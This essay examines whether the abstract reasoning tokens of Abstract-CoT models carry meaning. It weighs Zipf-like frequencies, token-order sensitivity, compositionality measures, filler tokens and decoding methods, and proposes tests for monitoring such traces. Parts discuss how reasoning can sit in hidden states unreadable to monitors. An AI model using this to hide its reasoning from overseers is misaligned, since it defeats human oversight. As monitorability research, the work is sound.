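Humpback whale song raises the same issue on a larger scale. In *Whale song shows language-like statistical structure* (2025), Arnon, Kirby and colleagues analysed eight years of recordings. They divided the song into units using a method that infants seem to use on speech. The next sound is usually easier to predict within a word than at the end of one. Cutting the song at unlikely transitions gave units whose frequencies followed a power law.

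In August 2026, Scientific American's *Birdsong follows a fundamental law of human language* reported that the same method had then shown a close match to Zipf's law in Bengalese finches. Simon Kirby, who co-wrote both studies, accepts that the units probably don't have specific meanings as words do. He thinks the pattern arises because animals learn these songs from one another. A few very common units may give a learner familiar landmarks in a stream of sound.

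Richard Futrell, a computational linguist, told Scientific American that "a million different things" can produce Zipf's law, though he thinks the case for a connection with learning is growing. An experiment by James and Sakata, who taught young zebra finches songs with shuffled syllables, adds to that case. *Zebra finches transform manipulated songs with shuffled syllables to exhibit linguistic laws* (Youngblood, 2026) found that the birds changed the songs in ways that made them fit laws like Zipf's.

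But such patterns may not require learning from other animals. James (2026), in *Pervasive patterns in bird songs resemble those in human speech and song*, compared 367 bird species and found that the speech-like patterns did not depend on whether a species learns its song. If Zipf's law behaves like those patterns, it can't show that communication is learned either.

Kirby's explanation is relevant to Abstract-CoT because the warm-up also repeatedly trains a learner on earlier output. A skewed set of tokens might be easier for the model to learn and reproduce from one round to the next. If so, the curve would be evidence of how easily the model learned the code, and the tokens could have no more specific meaning than notes in a song.

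### A likelihood ratio with invented numbers

Suppose researchers train 200 reasoning codes and use direct tests to establish that 100 are meaningful and 100 are not. They then plot the token frequencies and find a Zipf-like curve in 80 of the meaningful codes and 50 of the others. These numbers are invented, but they show how the calculation works:

LR = 0.80 / 0.50 = 1.6

Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. Someone who thought a new code was as likely to be meaningful as not would have prior odds of 1 to 1. A Zipf-like curve would raise them to 1.6 to 1, or a probability of about 62%. The pattern is only weak evidence because it appears not just in most of the meaningful codes but also in half of the others.

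A missing pattern would be somewhat stronger evidence in this example. The pattern is missing from 20 of the meaningful codes and 50 of the others, a ratio of 0.4, so its absence lowers the probability that a code is meaningful from 50% to 29%. If 80 of the meaningful codes and only five of the others passed a different test, the ratio would be 16, and passing would raise the probability to 94%.

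Searching for the right unit weakens the evidence further. Suppose the researchers count single tokens, pairs, triples and strings between separators, and report success if any of the four looks Zipf-like. If each count has the same chances as before and the four results are independent, the ratio becomes

LR = (1 − 0.2⁴) / (1 − 0.5⁴) = 0.998 / 0.938 ≈ 1.06

The probability then rises only from 50% to about 52%. Real counts of the same traces would not be independent, so the loss would be smaller, but not zero. This problem affects studies of audio tokens and birdsong whenever the researchers choose the unit partly because it fits Zipf's law. Ramji and colleagues avoided it by counting single tokens, the units the model uses.

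The ratio also depends on what "meaningful" means. Tokens that depend on the prompt might produce Zipf-like curves more often than tokens that don't, while compositional codes might produce them no more often than lists of labels. A ratio estimated for prompt dependence can't be used for compositionality.

No one has measured these proportions for learned reasoning codes. Tallying published examples would give a biased estimate, because researchers tend to look for Zipf's law where they already suspect structure and are less likely to publish when they don't find it. A better estimate would come from training many codes under the same conditions, including some whose training breaks the link between traces and prompts.

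### Choosing what to study next

Zipf's law has been more useful for choosing what to study further. Many audio codecs describe each moment of sound with several levels of tokens, from coarse to fine. Park and colleagues found that strings of first-level tokens fitted a power law best, with an average fit distance of 0.012, compared with 0.049 for levels two to four and 0.110 for levels five to eight. This supported their decision to analyse only the first level. In the whale and finch studies, the law gave researchers a reason to take seriously the units their segmentation method produced, and to look for other parallels between those units and language.

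The same approach could help with abstract tokens. If pairs or triples of tokens followed Zipf's law much more closely than those in a shuffled version of the same traces, they would be good candidates for closer study. An analyst should again choose the string length on one half of the traces and check it on the other.

The codec work suggests that comparing the frequency of each token is a better way to detect changes in a code than comparing exponents. Park and colleagues compared how often each codec used each token on clean and noisy speech. When the noise was recorded in places such as cafeterias and buses, codecs with larger differences tended to get lower ratings for their rebuilt speech, with a correlation of −0.76 across 12 codecs. The rank-frequency curve can miss such changes because it stays the same when two tokens swap frequencies.

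## Does sensitivity to token order show composition?

Shuffling the tokens in every trace that the Abstract-CoT model produced would also leave the rank-frequency curve unchanged. TOKEN_F would still be the most common, and every other token would keep its count. Composition depends on how parts combine, so a curve that doesn't depend on order can't measure it.

In a separate test, Ramji and colleagues shuffled the tokens in the model's traces before it answered, and its scores fell. This shows that token order affects the answers, but a code can depend on order without being compositional.

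### Two small codes

A model that draws each token independently at random from Zipfian frequencies produces a Zipf-like curve, but its code has no composition at all.

A fully compositional code can have a flat frequency curve. For example, a code could name 64 objects, one for each combination of eight shapes and eight colours, using a shape symbol followed by a colour symbol. If all the objects come up equally often, each of the 16 symbols makes up 6.25% of the total. The code is compositional because someone who knows that the shape comes first can learn all the symbols from eight well-chosen names and work out the other 56 names.

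If someone then reassigned the 64 names to the objects at random, every count would stay the same, including the counts of pairs. But two red objects would share a symbol only by chance, and a learner would have to memorise the whole list. So statistics computed from the strings alone can't establish composition, even if they take order into account. A test also has to use information about what the strings stand for.

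The curve could still be indirect evidence if Zipf-like frequencies and composition tended to arise together. In *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space*, De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues (2026) studied a related question by simulating learners that pass a code from one generation to the next. Each meaning was a string of 16 on-or-off features, and each learner saw only a sample of its tutor's code. The code became almost perfectly compositional within about 20 generations when all meanings were equally common, and a little more slowly when the frequencies of whole meanings followed Zipf's law. The most common meanings took longest to fit the compositional pattern, much as the common English verb "to be" is irregular and the rarer "to research" is regular.

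When the frequencies of the individual features followed Zipf's law, however, compositionality hovered around 0.4 out of 1, and learners almost never reproduced their tutors' signals exactly. The rarer features were nearly always off during training, so learners gained little by encoding them. The comparison with Abstract-CoT is loose, because De Ponte and colleagues controlled the frequencies of meanings, whereas the Abstract-CoT curve shows the frequencies of symbols. Still, the simulation gives no reason to think that Zipf-like frequencies among the parts favour composition.

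### Shuffling and truncating the traces

Ramji and colleagues had Qwen3-8B generate a trace, shuffled its tokens, and then had the model write its answer. For comparison, they shuffled the lines of written chains of thought, leaving each line intact. In a separate test, they cut the reasoning off after 32 tokens. The table shows the scores before and after each change.

| Reasoning and change | MATH-500 | HotpotQA | AlpacaEval |
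|---|---|---|---|
| Written, supervised: lines shuffled | 89.8 → 81.8 | 54.8 → 48.7 | 57.0 → 51.9 |
| Written, after RL: lines shuffled | 92.6 → 81.6 | 58.1 → 47.6 | 58.4 → 50.4 |
| Abstract, after warm-up: tokens shuffled | 87.4 → 83.2 | 53.3 → 48.0 | 55.6 → 51.9 |
| Abstract, after RL: tokens shuffled | 90.6 → 82.8 | 57.9 → 49.2 | 60.3 → 54.3 |
| Written, after RL: first 32 tokens only | 92.6 → 80.9 | 58.1 → 51.0 | 58.4 → 53.4 |
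| Abstract, after RL: first 32 tokens only | 90.8 → 84.6 | 58.6 → 52.4 | 60.6 → 55.5 |

Shuffling the traces after reinforcement learning lowers the MATH-500 score by 7.8 points. That drop is too large to be noise, because the standard error of a difference between two scores on 500 problems is about two points. The traces therefore have a causal effect on the answers. By contrast, one model in *CALR* (2026) that reasons in discrete codes kept almost all its accuracy when the experimenters randomised or deleted them.

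Reinforcement learning seems to have made token order more important, since the drop in score from shuffling grew on all three tests. On MATH-500, it raised the normal score by 3.2 points but left the shuffled score about the same, so the whole gain depended on token order. On AlpacaEval, about half of the gain remained after shuffling. This may be because reinforcement learning also trained the answers themselves, and better prose scores higher on AlpacaEval.

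Ramji and colleagues call the shuffling result "compelling evidence of learned compositional behavior". They reason that a model that has learned to produce meaningful sequences should be sensitive to changes in them, as it is to changes in written language.

### Other reasons for the drop

With its reasoning tokens shuffled, the fully trained model scored 82.8 on MATH-500, close to the original model's 82.4 before any training. Supervised training on answers without reasoning had produced a score of 85.8, so the shuffled trace may be worse than no trace. A direct comparison would require removing the trace from the Abstract-CoT model itself.

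The model learned to write answers after traces in its own usual order, so a shuffled trace could lower its scores simply by being unfamiliar. The truncation results fit this explanation. On all three tests, the model scored higher with only the first 32 tokens in their original order than with all the tokens in random order, although the gap on MATH-500 was only 1.8 points.

Further training could help show whether shuffling lowers accuracy because the new order is unfamiliar or because information is lost. Experimenters could keep the same traces, shuffle their tokens, and train the model to answer from the shuffled versions. If accuracy returned to about 90, the original order probably carried little information needed for the answers. They would also have to give a second model the same training without traces, in case the first had learned to ignore them.

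Shuffling the tokens changes both their order and the hidden states computed from them, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which change caused it.

The model can also work on the problem again while writing its answer. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) removed OLMo-3.1-32B's written reasoning and tested the model on AIME 2025. It solved 28% of the problems when it could write freely, but none when it had to answer immediately. Ramji and colleagues don't describe requiring an immediate answer, so their scores on shuffled traces probably combine what the model got from the trace with what it worked out afterwards.

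### Order without composition, and composition without order

A code can depend on token order even if its tokens have no systematic meanings, as with the digits of a combination lock. An experiment in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* shows that a learned code can be similar. One network used three-symbol messages to describe objects with two attributes, each with 100 possible values, and a second network had to identify both attributes. In one of the resulting codes, particular positions mostly stood for particular attributes, while in another every position carried information about both. Both codes worked for more than 99% of new combinations of attribute values.

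Shuffling the symbols within each message reduced accuracy on both attributes together to about 0% for both codes, even though the more entangled code had a compositionality score of only 0.05 out of 1 and the other scored 0.70. Since order sensitivity doesn't distinguish these two codes, a drop of 7.8 points can't show that abstract tokens are compositional.

The test can also miss composition. In the code for shapes and colours, the shape symbols are all different from the colour symbols, so a reader who knows them can understand a name in either order. Shuffling the symbols within each name would therefore not make it harder to understand, even though the code is fully compositional.

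Written reasoning can be insensitive to order too. Chen and colleagues shuffled the lines of reasoning chains written by three models. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell by less than half a point for one model and didn't fall for the other two. Two of the models also did about as well when every word in the chain was out of place. This is partly because a chain usually states its answer somewhere. Hiding the answer wherever it appeared lowered one model's accuracy from 91.3% to 73.3%. Order mattered more for programming problems, where shuffling lines lowered scores by 2.5 to 9.6 points.

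The effect of shuffling also depends on the unit shuffled. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the models' ordinary tokens, many of which are fragments of words, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell to between 1% and 16%. Ramji and colleagues shuffled written reasoning by line and abstract reasoning by token, and found that performance usually fell more with written reasoning. But a line can contain a whole equation, and nobody knows whether an abstract token is more like a line, a word or a letter, so comparing the two drops doesn't show which kind of reasoning depends more on order.

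### Does a token contribute the same thing in new combinations?

Composition requires tokens to be reused with similar meanings. If TOKEN_C contributes "set up a ratio" in one trace, it should contribute something similar in other traces, including in combinations the model has never produced. Researchers who study codes that neural networks develop have several tests for this, most of which compare messages against known meanings.

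The most common measure is topographic similarity, which *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018) credits to Brighton and Kirby. It tests whether similar meanings have similar messages. An analyst measures the distance between every pair of meanings and between the corresponding messages, then calculates the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. In the shape-and-colour code, objects that differ in one attribute have names that differ in one symbol, and objects that differ in both have names that differ in two, so the correlation is 1. If the names are reassigned at random, the correlation is close to 0.

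Positional disentanglement, the score used for the two three-symbol codes, asks whether each position is about a single attribute:

posdis = average over positions of [I(s; a₁) − I(s; a₂)] / H(s)

Here s is the symbol at a position, a₁ is the attribute it gives the most information about, and a₂ is the attribute with the next most. In the shape-and-colour code, the first symbol has an entropy of 3 bits and gives 3 bits about shape and none about colour. The second symbol does the same for colour, so the score is 1. A related measure, bag-of-symbols disentanglement, counts how often each symbol appears and ignores its position, so it suits codes in which order doesn't matter.

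Positional disentanglement and bag-of-symbols disentanglement can give different scores for the same code. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* gives a small artificial code that scores 0.43 on the positional measure and 1 on the bag-of-symbols measure, and another that scores 1 and 0.42. An analyst who used only one measure on abstract tokens could miss a code that composes in a different way.

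Substitution tests change one symbol and check whether only one part of the meaning changes. In the less entangled of the three-symbol codes, swapping the third symbols between messages left the receiver's accuracy at 100% on one attribute but reduced it to 1% on the other. In the more entangled code, the same swap reduced accuracy on both, to 15% and 20%. A comparable test for abstract tokens would replace TOKEN_C with another token in many traces and check whether the answers change in the same limited way, rather than just becoming less accurate overall.

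A held-out recombination test checks whether a code works for attribute combinations that were left out of training. A high score on MATH-500 doesn't show this, because no one has established which parts its problems share with the training data or which tokens stand for those parts.

### Why success on new combinations is not enough

*Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* looked for a correlation between accuracy on new combinations and the three measures of composition within each of 141 experimental settings, and found a significant correlation in only four. In one setting, codes with over 98% accuracy on new combinations had positional scores from 0.02 to 0.72. *Emergent Communication* (2022) likewise found that better generalisation in games with images wasn't associated with higher topographic similarity.

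Later work attributes the missing correlation partly to the measures. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (Galke and Raviv, 2024) describes a reanalysis in which Conklin and Smith traced it to a flaw in topographic similarity. If a code has several forms for one meaning, two messages with the same meaning can look very different. Human languages have such variation and are still compositional. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) makes the same criticism of positional disentanglement, but accepts that codes with high scores on these measures are very likely to be compositional. A low score is therefore harder to interpret than a high one.

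A recent experiment shows that the two kinds of evidence can differ greatly. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, Capone (2026) trained one network to look at examples of a transformation, such as a rotation or a change of colours, and describe it in eight invented symbols. A second network had to apply the transformation to a new grid. The first network learned from rewards for good results, as in Abstract-CoT's reinforcement learning. With these symbols, the pair solved 15.8% of new three-step transformations exactly, compared with 19.2% when the message was a continuous vector.

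The second network needed the right message to solve unseen two-step transformations. When it received a message from a different example, the share of correct grid cells fell from 81% to 36%. Yet topographic similarity was low and positional disentanglement was near zero. The message for a two-step transformation contained the name of one of its steps only 4% of the time, against about 1% by chance. Capone concludes that the code composes "by some other route". The second network may instead have learned to generalise from messages that have no stable parts. Either way, an observer would learn little from a dictionary of the symbols.

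The experiment also shows that a recombination test can easily be too lenient. Capone found that only six of 212 two-step combinations left out of training produced a new transformation. The others were equivalent to something the networks had already practised, for instance because two rotations make another rotation. Of 300 three-step combinations, 100 produced a new transformation. Mathematics problems would need a similar check, since a problem with new wording and numbers may require a familiar sequence of operations.

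### Newer measures

Several measures from 2025 and 2026 allow for less regular kinds of composition. In many languages, a single ending expresses two attributes at once, such as person and number, and a measure designed for one symbol per attribute will give this a lower score. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) therefore recalculates topographic similarity after merging pairs of attributes. If the score rises, the code probably expresses some attributes together. *CtD* (2026) uses five measures, including one that looks for the best match between a code's messages and phrases in ordinary language.

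*Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) searches for meaningful units instead of assuming that every symbol is one. It measures how many meanings each unit has and how many units share a meaning. In the invented codes it examined, units tended to stand for about one element of meaning, which suggests some composition. This approach would suit abstract traces, where a meaningful unit might be a recurring pair or triple of tokens, but it needs a description of what each trace is about.

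Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, do without meanings altogether. They split an object into two parts and ask how much new structure appears when the parts are put together:

C = K(m | m₁, m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the best models of the two parts, and m is the best model of the whole. A model contains the regularities that make the data shorter to describe, and K is the length of the shortest program that produces m from m₁ and m₂. For example, if two pieces of software each contain the same block of code once, turning the block into a function saves space only when the two are considered together, so the function is new structure. K can't be computed exactly, so the measure has to be approximated.

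For the random Zipf code, C would be close to zero, because the same list of frequencies is the best model of both halves of a long sample and of the whole. C would also be close to zero for two long samples of shape-and-colour names, because either sample alone is enough to learn how the names are built. The structure would affect C only if an analyst joined shorter pieces. Because C is calculated only from the strings, reassigning the names to different objects would not change it. Elmoznino and colleagues' method can find structure in traces at several scales, but it can't show that the structure corresponds to anything in the problems.

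The model could also compose information in its hidden states. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the vector for a new combination of attributes can be reconstructed by adding contributions learned from other combinations. An analyst could run the same test on the hidden states at abstract-token positions, using problems built from known operations. If the reconstruction worked for new combinations but the tokens showed no reuse, the model would be combining information systematically in its vectors, and the token sequence would reveal little about how it reasons.

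## Can the content of reasoning tokens be decoded?

An abstract trace can be studied through its sequence of token names, such as C, AE, F, or through the hidden states at the tokens' positions, which don't appear in the output. The rank-frequency curve counts only the names. A trace could help the model through its hidden states even if the names revealed almost nothing about the problem, and experiments with filler tokens show that this can happen in large models. Researchers have recovered intermediate results from several forms of latent reasoning without using a frequency law.

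### How much the names can carry

The name TOKEN_F determines only the initial embedding at its position. The following layers add information from the prompt and earlier tokens to the hidden state there. Each layer also turns the hidden state into vectors called keys and values, and the model uses these, rather than the name itself, to compute the answer at later positions.

An observer who sees only the names has less to work with. With 64 tokens and 128 positions, a trace can carry at most

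128 × log₂ 64 = 768 bits

If the token frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly, the limit falls to about 622 bits, while a single hidden state takes tens of thousands of bits to store.

Random sampling further lowers the limit for the names. Suppose someone who knew the prompt and the trace so far would still have 3 bits of uncertainty about each next token. Each token could then give at most 4.86 − 3 = 1.86 bits about the prompt, and a 60-token trace at most 112 bits. That would still be enough to record eleven whole numbers below 1,000, so capacity doesn't rule out a readable code.

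The hidden states can store results the model has already computed, such as the product of two numbers, but they contain no information about the prompt that the model couldn't get by rereading it. A decoder that recovers only the topic of the question therefore doesn't show that any reasoning took place in the trace.

### Filler tokens

Filler tokens are dots, counting numbers or other sequences that are the same for every question, so the mutual information between their identities and the prompt is exactly zero.

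Early results with filler tokens were mostly discouraging. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) noted in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered directly. Small transformers could learn to use it, but only when trained on tasks whose steps can run in parallel. Goyal and colleagues had tried a special pause token. According to Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) in *Reading Between the Dots*, it helped models that had seen pauses throughout pre-training, but gave mixed results when added only during fine-tuning.

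The pause-token baseline in the Abstract-CoT experiment fits this history. It scored below the untrained model on all three main tests, for every model Ramji and colleagues used. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pauses, because the baseline also lost its written working. Ramji and colleagues inserted the maximum number of pauses before each answer. If that was 128, as for abstract traces, the average MATH-500 output of 142 tokens included only 14 tokens of answer, while the original model wrote 1,205 tokens.

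Newer and larger models can use filler without special training. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on mathematics problems that it had to answer immediately. Adding filler before the answer raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. Brauer and colleagues later found gains from filler in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.

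| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact and add a given number | 54% → 72% | not tested |
| Recall two facts and add them | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Find a letter in a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler placed before the question didn't help, which suggests that the models used the extra positions to work on the question.

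Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to examine the hidden states at the filler positions. This method converts a hidden state from any layer into scores for vocabulary tokens, as if it came from the last layer. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two facts, the first appeared early in the filler and the second later. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both facts usually still appeared but the sum did not.

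They also tested whether the model used this content. They paired questions that added the same number to different facts, each followed by the same 100 dots. They then copied the keys and values at the dots from the first question into the model's processing of the second. The visible tokens didn't change, but the first question's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's candidates, and in 13% of cases the model switched to that answer. With the equations, the same operation changed the answer in 35% of cases but produced the other question's answer in only 6%, so most of the changes came from disrupting the calculation.

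Their decoder needs no labelled examples. It collects logit-lens scores across the filler, subtracts the average over many questions, and gives the 50 highest-scoring tokens to a language model to interpret. With the best interpreter, it recovered 82% to 94% of the intermediate values. Because a capable interpreter might guess these values, Brauer and colleagues also tested it with the true ones removed from the list. The test indicated that the interpreter had been choosing from the listed tokens. Even without an interpreter, the right value was among the top two tokens in 35% to 85% of examples.

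So an observer can sometimes read parts of the solution from a sequence's hidden states even when the token names carry no information about the question. A frequency count would miss this. However, these tasks were short and had clear intermediate values, and most mathematics problems are messier.

### When the choice of filler matters

How well a sequence without information works can depend on what it consists of. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on three tasks and found gains of up to 13 percentage points from filler. The best filler varied with the model, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt.

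Order mattered too. When Qwen3-235B counted the variables in a piece of code, a list of animal names helped much more than Fibonacci numbers, though neither had anything to do with the question. Putting 50 tokens of animal names before 50 tokens of Fibonacci numbers kept most of the benefit, but the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. This weakens Ramji and colleagues' argument from shuffling, since a model can be sensitive to the order of tokens that carry no information about the problem.

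Some of the benefit of filler may not come from work on the question. Filler still helped Qwen3-235B on multiplication problems without worked examples when Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions from reading anything before them. They suggest that the filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention, or that the shift in position may have helped.

Their training experiment is even closer to Abstract-CoT. Reinforcement learning gave Qwen3-235B strong preferences for particular filler tokens, but the filler gave no lasting benefit at test time. The Abstract-CoT model differs in that it scored higher after reinforcement learning. Still, a model can learn to favour some tokens over others without getting a lasting benefit from them.

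A token can also have side effects from earlier training. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025), using more than 64 padding tokens badly hurt performance in every model except Llama-3.1-8B, which did best with them. Llama has no dedicated padding token and uses its end-of-sequence marker instead. Abstract tokens start with random embeddings, so they don't begin with such effects, but they may acquire some during the warm-up.

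### Recovering solutions from latent vectors

Coconut and CODI, the two latent methods that Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied, reason in continuous vectors. On the logic problems, where the models hardly needed their latent steps, Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could answer directly, with written reasoning, or with latent reasoning. These models' accuracy when answering directly was within 0.4 percentage points of their accuracy with latent reasoning. The advantage of latent reasoning in earlier comparisons probably came from the extra training, not the latent steps.

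They therefore looked for content only in arithmetic, where the steps did matter. At each of six latent positions, they listed the ten vocabulary tokens closest to the vector. They then searched backwards from the final answer for the numbers in a known solution, requiring each operand to appear before its result. One problem asks how long Carmen spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The tokens closest to Coconut's vectors included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two products and their sum.

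Across four models, the search found a complete known solution for 65% to 93% of correct answers when numbers in the question could count as operands. When they couldn't, one model still reached 65%, but the other three dropped to between 8% and 17%, because their vectors held results and rarely operands. As a check, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. Even the best of five such solutions turned up only 2% to 8% of the time, so the lists weren't so long that any solution would match.

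A monitor usually won't have the solution in advance. For that case, Dilgren and Wiegreffe take the top number at a position and list the calculations that could have produced it from earlier results or numbers in the question. They then change an operand and run the model again. If the 30 came from three crosswords at 10 minutes each, it should become 60 when Carmen solves six.

Each step gets three such trials. For the smaller Coconut model, 93% of correct answers had a solution in which every step passed at least one trial, and 67% had one in which every step passed all three. The rates for the larger Coconut model were up to 49 percentage points lower. The method verified far fewer solutions for wrong answers, so a failure to decode a solution could be a sign that the answer is wrong.

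A decoded number that changes when the question changes is better evidence than a plausible number found once. But it doesn't show that the model uses the number to reach its answer, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that it does. They also warn that the models may be readable because they learned from written solutions. Coconut's training replaces written steps with latent ones, one at a time. Abstract-CoT's warm-up also uses written reasoning, but it doesn't tie particular tokens to particular steps, so the model's hidden states may be harder to read.

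Numbers and words may also be easier to find in earlier layers. At an abstract position, the last layer has to predict the next abstract token, so its closest vocabulary tokens will mostly be abstract ones. An analyst should therefore search the earlier layers too, which the logit lens allows. Brauer and colleagues applied it at every layer.

### A decoder trained with the code

*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* trains a codebook of 10,000 tokens together with a decoder that reconstructs the written reasoning. The language model then learns to produce these tokens, while the decoder learns to turn their embeddings back into written reasoning. Training at this stage blocks the decoder's signal from reaching the language model, so the decoder's errors don't change it.

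The decoder receives neither the question nor the language model's hidden states, so anything specific it gets right must come from the token names or lucky guessing. Traces on grade-school problems average 6.5 tokens, which can encode about 86 bits. For a question about running 60-metre sprints, the decoder produced "3*60 = 180" and then "180*3 = 540", which is the correct answer, so the names of these tokens clearly carry content.

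It is less clear that the decoded text is the reasoning the model used. Some errors are harmless, such as "miles" for "metres" or "Ethan" for "Eliza". A more troubling example is a problem about a lemon tree that costs $90 to plant and $3 a year to maintain, and produces over two million lemons a year at $1.50 each. The model correctly answers that the tree will make money after one year. But the decoded text multiplies 90 by 1.50 to get 135, then multiplies that by 12, which doesn't lead to the answer.

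*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* treats this as noise in the reconstruction and calls the tokens "a reliable causal carrier" of the calculation. That may be right if the decoder misinterpreted the tokens. But the model could also have computed the answer from the question and its hidden states, and published examples of decoded text can't show which happened.

In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) describes the general difficulty as an attribution problem. A trained language component attached to another network can produce fluent, accurate descriptions from its own knowledge, even when the network's representations contain little information. This decoder was trained on about a million written solutions, so it had learned the typical form of a solution.

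Reinforcement learning adds a reward for useful decoded text. A separate model is given the question and the decoded reasoning, and the trace gets extra reward if that model answers correctly. Without this reward, accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 63.3% to 59.6%, so the reward seems to help. But because the separate model is also given the question, it may answer easy problems correctly even when the decoded text is bad.

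Editing the tokens would test this directly. Suppose an experimenter found a substitution that changed the decoded "3*60" to "4*60", and the rest of the decoded calculation changed to match. The model's own answer should then change from 540 to 720. If it stayed at 540, the decoder would be picking up something that the model didn't use.

### Testing an abstract code

Abstract-CoT has no such decoder, and its developers can't yet monitor the traces in human terms. In their later post, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo explain that analysts can examine the tokens' embeddings in isolation, but that a proper safety assessment would require understanding what the tokens do in context, which is still hard. But they think discrete tokens give analysts something to work with that continuous vectors don't.

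The cheapest place to start is with the traces alone. An analyst would generate many traces per prompt and ask whether the names carry information about the prompt beyond what the trace's length and each token's position already reveal:

I(Z; X | length, position)

Estimates of mutual information come out too high in small samples. For 64 tokens, k kinds of prompt and N independent tokens, the error is roughly

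63 × (k − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

With 60,000 tokens, this error is 0.007 bits for ten kinds of problem but 0.38 bits for 500 separate prompts. The real error would be larger because tokens within a trace aren't independent. A safer baseline comes from randomly reassigning whole traces among prompts whose traces have the same length and repeating the calculation, and only the excess over that baseline counts.

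The size of the excess matters as much as its statistical significance. Liu converted a video model's hidden states into eight symbols and compared their use across types of action, with random noise as a baseline. The differences were highly significant, but the symbols carried only 0.04 to 0.12 bits of information about the action, out of a possible 3. An abstract code with a similar result would be informative, but would carry far too little information to recover the full reasoning.

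Swapping traces between prompts would show whether this information affects the answer. The experimenter gives the model one problem with the trace from another of the same type and length, and lets it recompute the hidden states. Because replacing any trace might be disruptive, the control is a second trace that the model generated for the original problem. The model should answer immediately, before it can work through the problem again in text. If the swapped trace shifts the answer towards the other problem's answer, the names carry specific content. If it reduces accuracy no more than the control does, they probably don't.

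Replacing one token at a time would show which tokens carry content. The best measure for this test is the change in the probability of the correct answer, because replacing a token that matters may not make a right answer wrong. The substitute should be about as common as the original, because a rare token could lower that probability just by being unfamiliar. Essentially the same test showed how much of the LazImpa networks' messages was padding.

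None of these changes separates the names from the hidden states, but an experimenter can do so by keeping the names and stopping the trace positions from attending to the prompt. The hidden states then contain only what the tokens provide. The table shows what to expect if all the useful content is in either the names or the hidden states.

| Token names | Hidden states | Accuracy if the names hold the content | Accuracy if the hidden states hold the content |
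|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | High | High |
| Original | Recomputed without the prompt | High | Low |
| From another problem | Recomputed with the original prompt | Low | High |
| Original | Copied from another problem with the same trace | High | Low |

The last row is the transplant that Brauer and colleagues performed on dots. Two problems would rarely produce the same abstract trace, so the experimenter would have to force the same trace on both. Results between the extremes are likely, and a low score might only mean that the model had never processed such hidden states. Rerunning the second row with random names would help control for this, because those hidden states would be just as unfamiliar. If the original names did better than random ones, they must be contributing something.

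The hardest test is to predict intermediate results on new problems. An analyst would train one small decoder on the token names and another on the hidden states, then test both on kinds of problem not in their training data. A third decoder, given only the prompt, would show how much of their success comes from recognising the question or working out the result from scratch. The analyst could also use the same labelled problems to test recombination.

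In the example from the Abstract-CoT paper, a car drives out at 60 km/h, rests for half an hour and returns at 80 km/h, taking four hours in all. The distance each way is 120 km. If the trip takes seven and a half hours instead, the distance is 240 km, and the output of a decoder that has found the calculation should reflect the change. If the decoder can do this from the token names alone, people could monitor the code by reading traces, but if it needs the hidden states, they would need access to the model's internals.

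### What frequencies add

Token frequencies can't replace these tests, but they help in planning them. An analyst who wants to see the rarest of 64 tokens 100 times needs about 500 traces of 60 tokens each if the frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly, but more than 8,000 if they follow the curve produced by random Gaussian scores.

Frequencies also show which tokens may be unused or have no effect. A token that never appears can be left out of a dictionary. If a token appears only once or twice, collecting more of its natural uses and then replacing the token in them would help show whether it has any effect.

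*MemCode* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how counts can make a learned code more useful. The system labels each fact in an AI agent's memory with codes from a codebook of 1,024, then finds related facts by checking which codes often occur together. Adding this search raised accuracy on questions that combine several facts from 59.6% to 64.9%. During training, the researchers revived codes that had fallen out of use.

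Very common codes are poor clues, so Li and colleagues give each code in a query the weight

ln[(N + 1) / (n + 1)]

where N is the number of stored facts and n is the number containing the code. Applied to 1,000 abstract traces, this would give a weight of 0.05 to a token found in 950 of them and 3.9 to one found in 20. If TOKEN_F appears in nearly every trace, an analyst looking for signs of a particular kind of problem should mostly ignore it.

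We also need token frequencies to judge whether two tokens belong together. Suppose TOKEN_F makes up 21% of all tokens and TOKEN_C 5%. In a sample of 60,000 tokens, TOKEN_F would come directly before TOKEN_C about 630 times by chance, so finding 630 such pairs would not suggest that the two belong together. If two tokens each had a share of 0.33%, we would expect one to come directly before the other less than once by chance. Seeing that pair 20 times would be a good reason to examine the traces that contain it, if they come from many different prompts.
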